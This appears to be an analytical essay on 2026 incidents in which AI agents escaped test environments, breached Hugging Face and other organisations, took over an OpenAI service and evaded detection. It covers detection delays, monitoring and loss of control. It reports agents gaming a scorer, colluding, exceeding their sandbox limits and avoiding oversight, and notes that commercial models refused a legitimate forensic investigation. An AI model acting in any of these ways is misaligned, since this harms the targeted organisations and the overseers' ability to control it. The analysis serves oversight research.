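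Agents tried and failed to sabotage OpenAI's own test by replacing a trusted piece of software in the shared service with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its computers had loaded this version, but they would have if the right part of the test had restarted.

### How long people took

Like OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's reached outside computers. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. The earliest test dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. One of the models published a malicious program that ran on 15 systems.

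In another case, access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, began on 18 June 2026, but nobody told the government until 10 September.

| Case | Began | Noticed | Stopped or disclosed | Agents | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic banned accounts over ten days and published its account in November | Groups of Claude agents | Break-ins at a handful of about 30 targets |
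| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | By 30 July | Disclosed 30 July | Agents from three models | Break-ins at three organisations |
| First message board at OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | Service taken offline 5 July, but a new board appeared on 8 July | Several | Unauthorised use of the internet |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | Government told 10 September | At least one | Access to a government portal |
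| Takeover of OpenAI's software service | 26 June | 5 July, although an alarm about related activity went off on 27 June | 5 July | Several | Service crashed and needed rebuilding |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | About 700 | Theft of credentials and private code |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | 20 July | Several | Agents read 956 stored secrets |

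During the 84-day Medicare delay, the government had no reason to check its own systems, and this would have been just as true if the agent had worked slowly.

At OpenAI, too, the longest delays had little to do with the agents' speed. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, the day after agents took over the software service, an alarm went off. Staff traced it to agents using the service to exchange messages during the ExploitGym test, and decided to let the test continue.

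The agents continued for another week, until their activity crashed the service on 4 July. Staff then discovered the takeover and shut the service down, but the managers responsible for such incidents did not yet understand that the agents had been working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

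Staff who notice a problem in time must also judge it correctly. In June, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity within about a day of the takeover but missed the takeover itself. Unlike Knight Capital's employees, who had ignored 97 e-mails, they read the warning, but they wrongly thought it harmless. Slower agents would have done less during the following week, but they would also have looked less alarming, so staff would have had even less reason to stop them.

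At Hugging Face, speed made a large difference. The agents took about 44 hours to get from the first leak of private information to the company's private code. In that time, agents thirty times slower would have done only about an hour and a half of that work and would not yet have run a command. But Hugging Face might have taken longer to notice slower agents, because its monitoring software detected the attack by connecting many suspicious signals. The attack also took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day.

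Speed also mattered on 19 July. After OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, the agents went through hundreds of stored secrets, took control of the computer hosting the one they were using, and had created a new administrator account by 16:48. Staff removed 22 such accounts in the first hours of 20 July. At a thirtieth of the speed, the agents would have taken almost six days to do what they did in those four and three-quarter hours, and staff would have stepped in near the start.

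Hugging Face also used AI to defend itself faster. It gave models a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to run GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on its own computers.

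OpenAI now has AI systems that read its agents' reasoning and alert staff. It says these would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though that is easier to claim now that it knows what to look for. Staff must also now pause the activity that triggered an alarm if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule may be more important than the new monitoring, since the alarm in June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

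### Escaped or contained?

These incidents can be read as early evidence that people already lose control of partial minds. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents from the internet and from one another, and failed at both. After the rebuild, agents were on the internet for eleven and a half days before an alarm led OpenAI to shut them down. The agents made mistakes, depended on computers that other people controlled, and misunderstood how their own test worked, but they still broke into a company that defended itself. The incidents would probably meet the European definition of loss of control, which includes failing to direct a model reliably.

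They can also be read as evidence that such failures are discovered and that people can stop them. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access about two days after the break-in began. OpenAI began stopping the tests the day it understood what was happening, and by 23 July it reported having shut down all work with that family of models. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Nobody died, and no essential service is known to have failed. This was not a loss of control by the stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

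Both readings are accurate about July, but the second is weaker as a prediction. The agents were trying to get a passing score and put most of their effort into deceiving an automatic scorer. Agents trying to avoid being shut down would have had more reason to hide from OpenAI's staff, and it is unclear how much longer the staff would have taken to find them. The first reading has a weakness too, because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that its customers' agents normally have. In OpenAI's early experiments, restoring the usual instructions and software made the agents more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during the same test.

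The known cases are also a poor sample. The table leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, so it makes detection look more dependable than it is. Companies and journalists also focus more on dramatic cases than on the many tests in which agents stay within their limits. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies and wants the companies to keep systematic records and independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious cases.

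Even the investigation at OpenAI was limited. The three outside researchers spent six days at the company. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove confidential information from what they published. The researchers could not run the research model that did most of the damage. For much of their analysis they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for about 5% of the activity.

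All these agents were fast, and those in the espionage campaign and at OpenAI were very good at attacking computers, the skill that mattered most. The cases are therefore much better evidence about fast machines with uneven abilities than about slow ones. The forgetful program could not have kept up with the attack on Hugging Face, but a machine that slow might have gone unnoticed in the review of 27 June, when people had found agents doing something they shouldn't and decided to let them continue.
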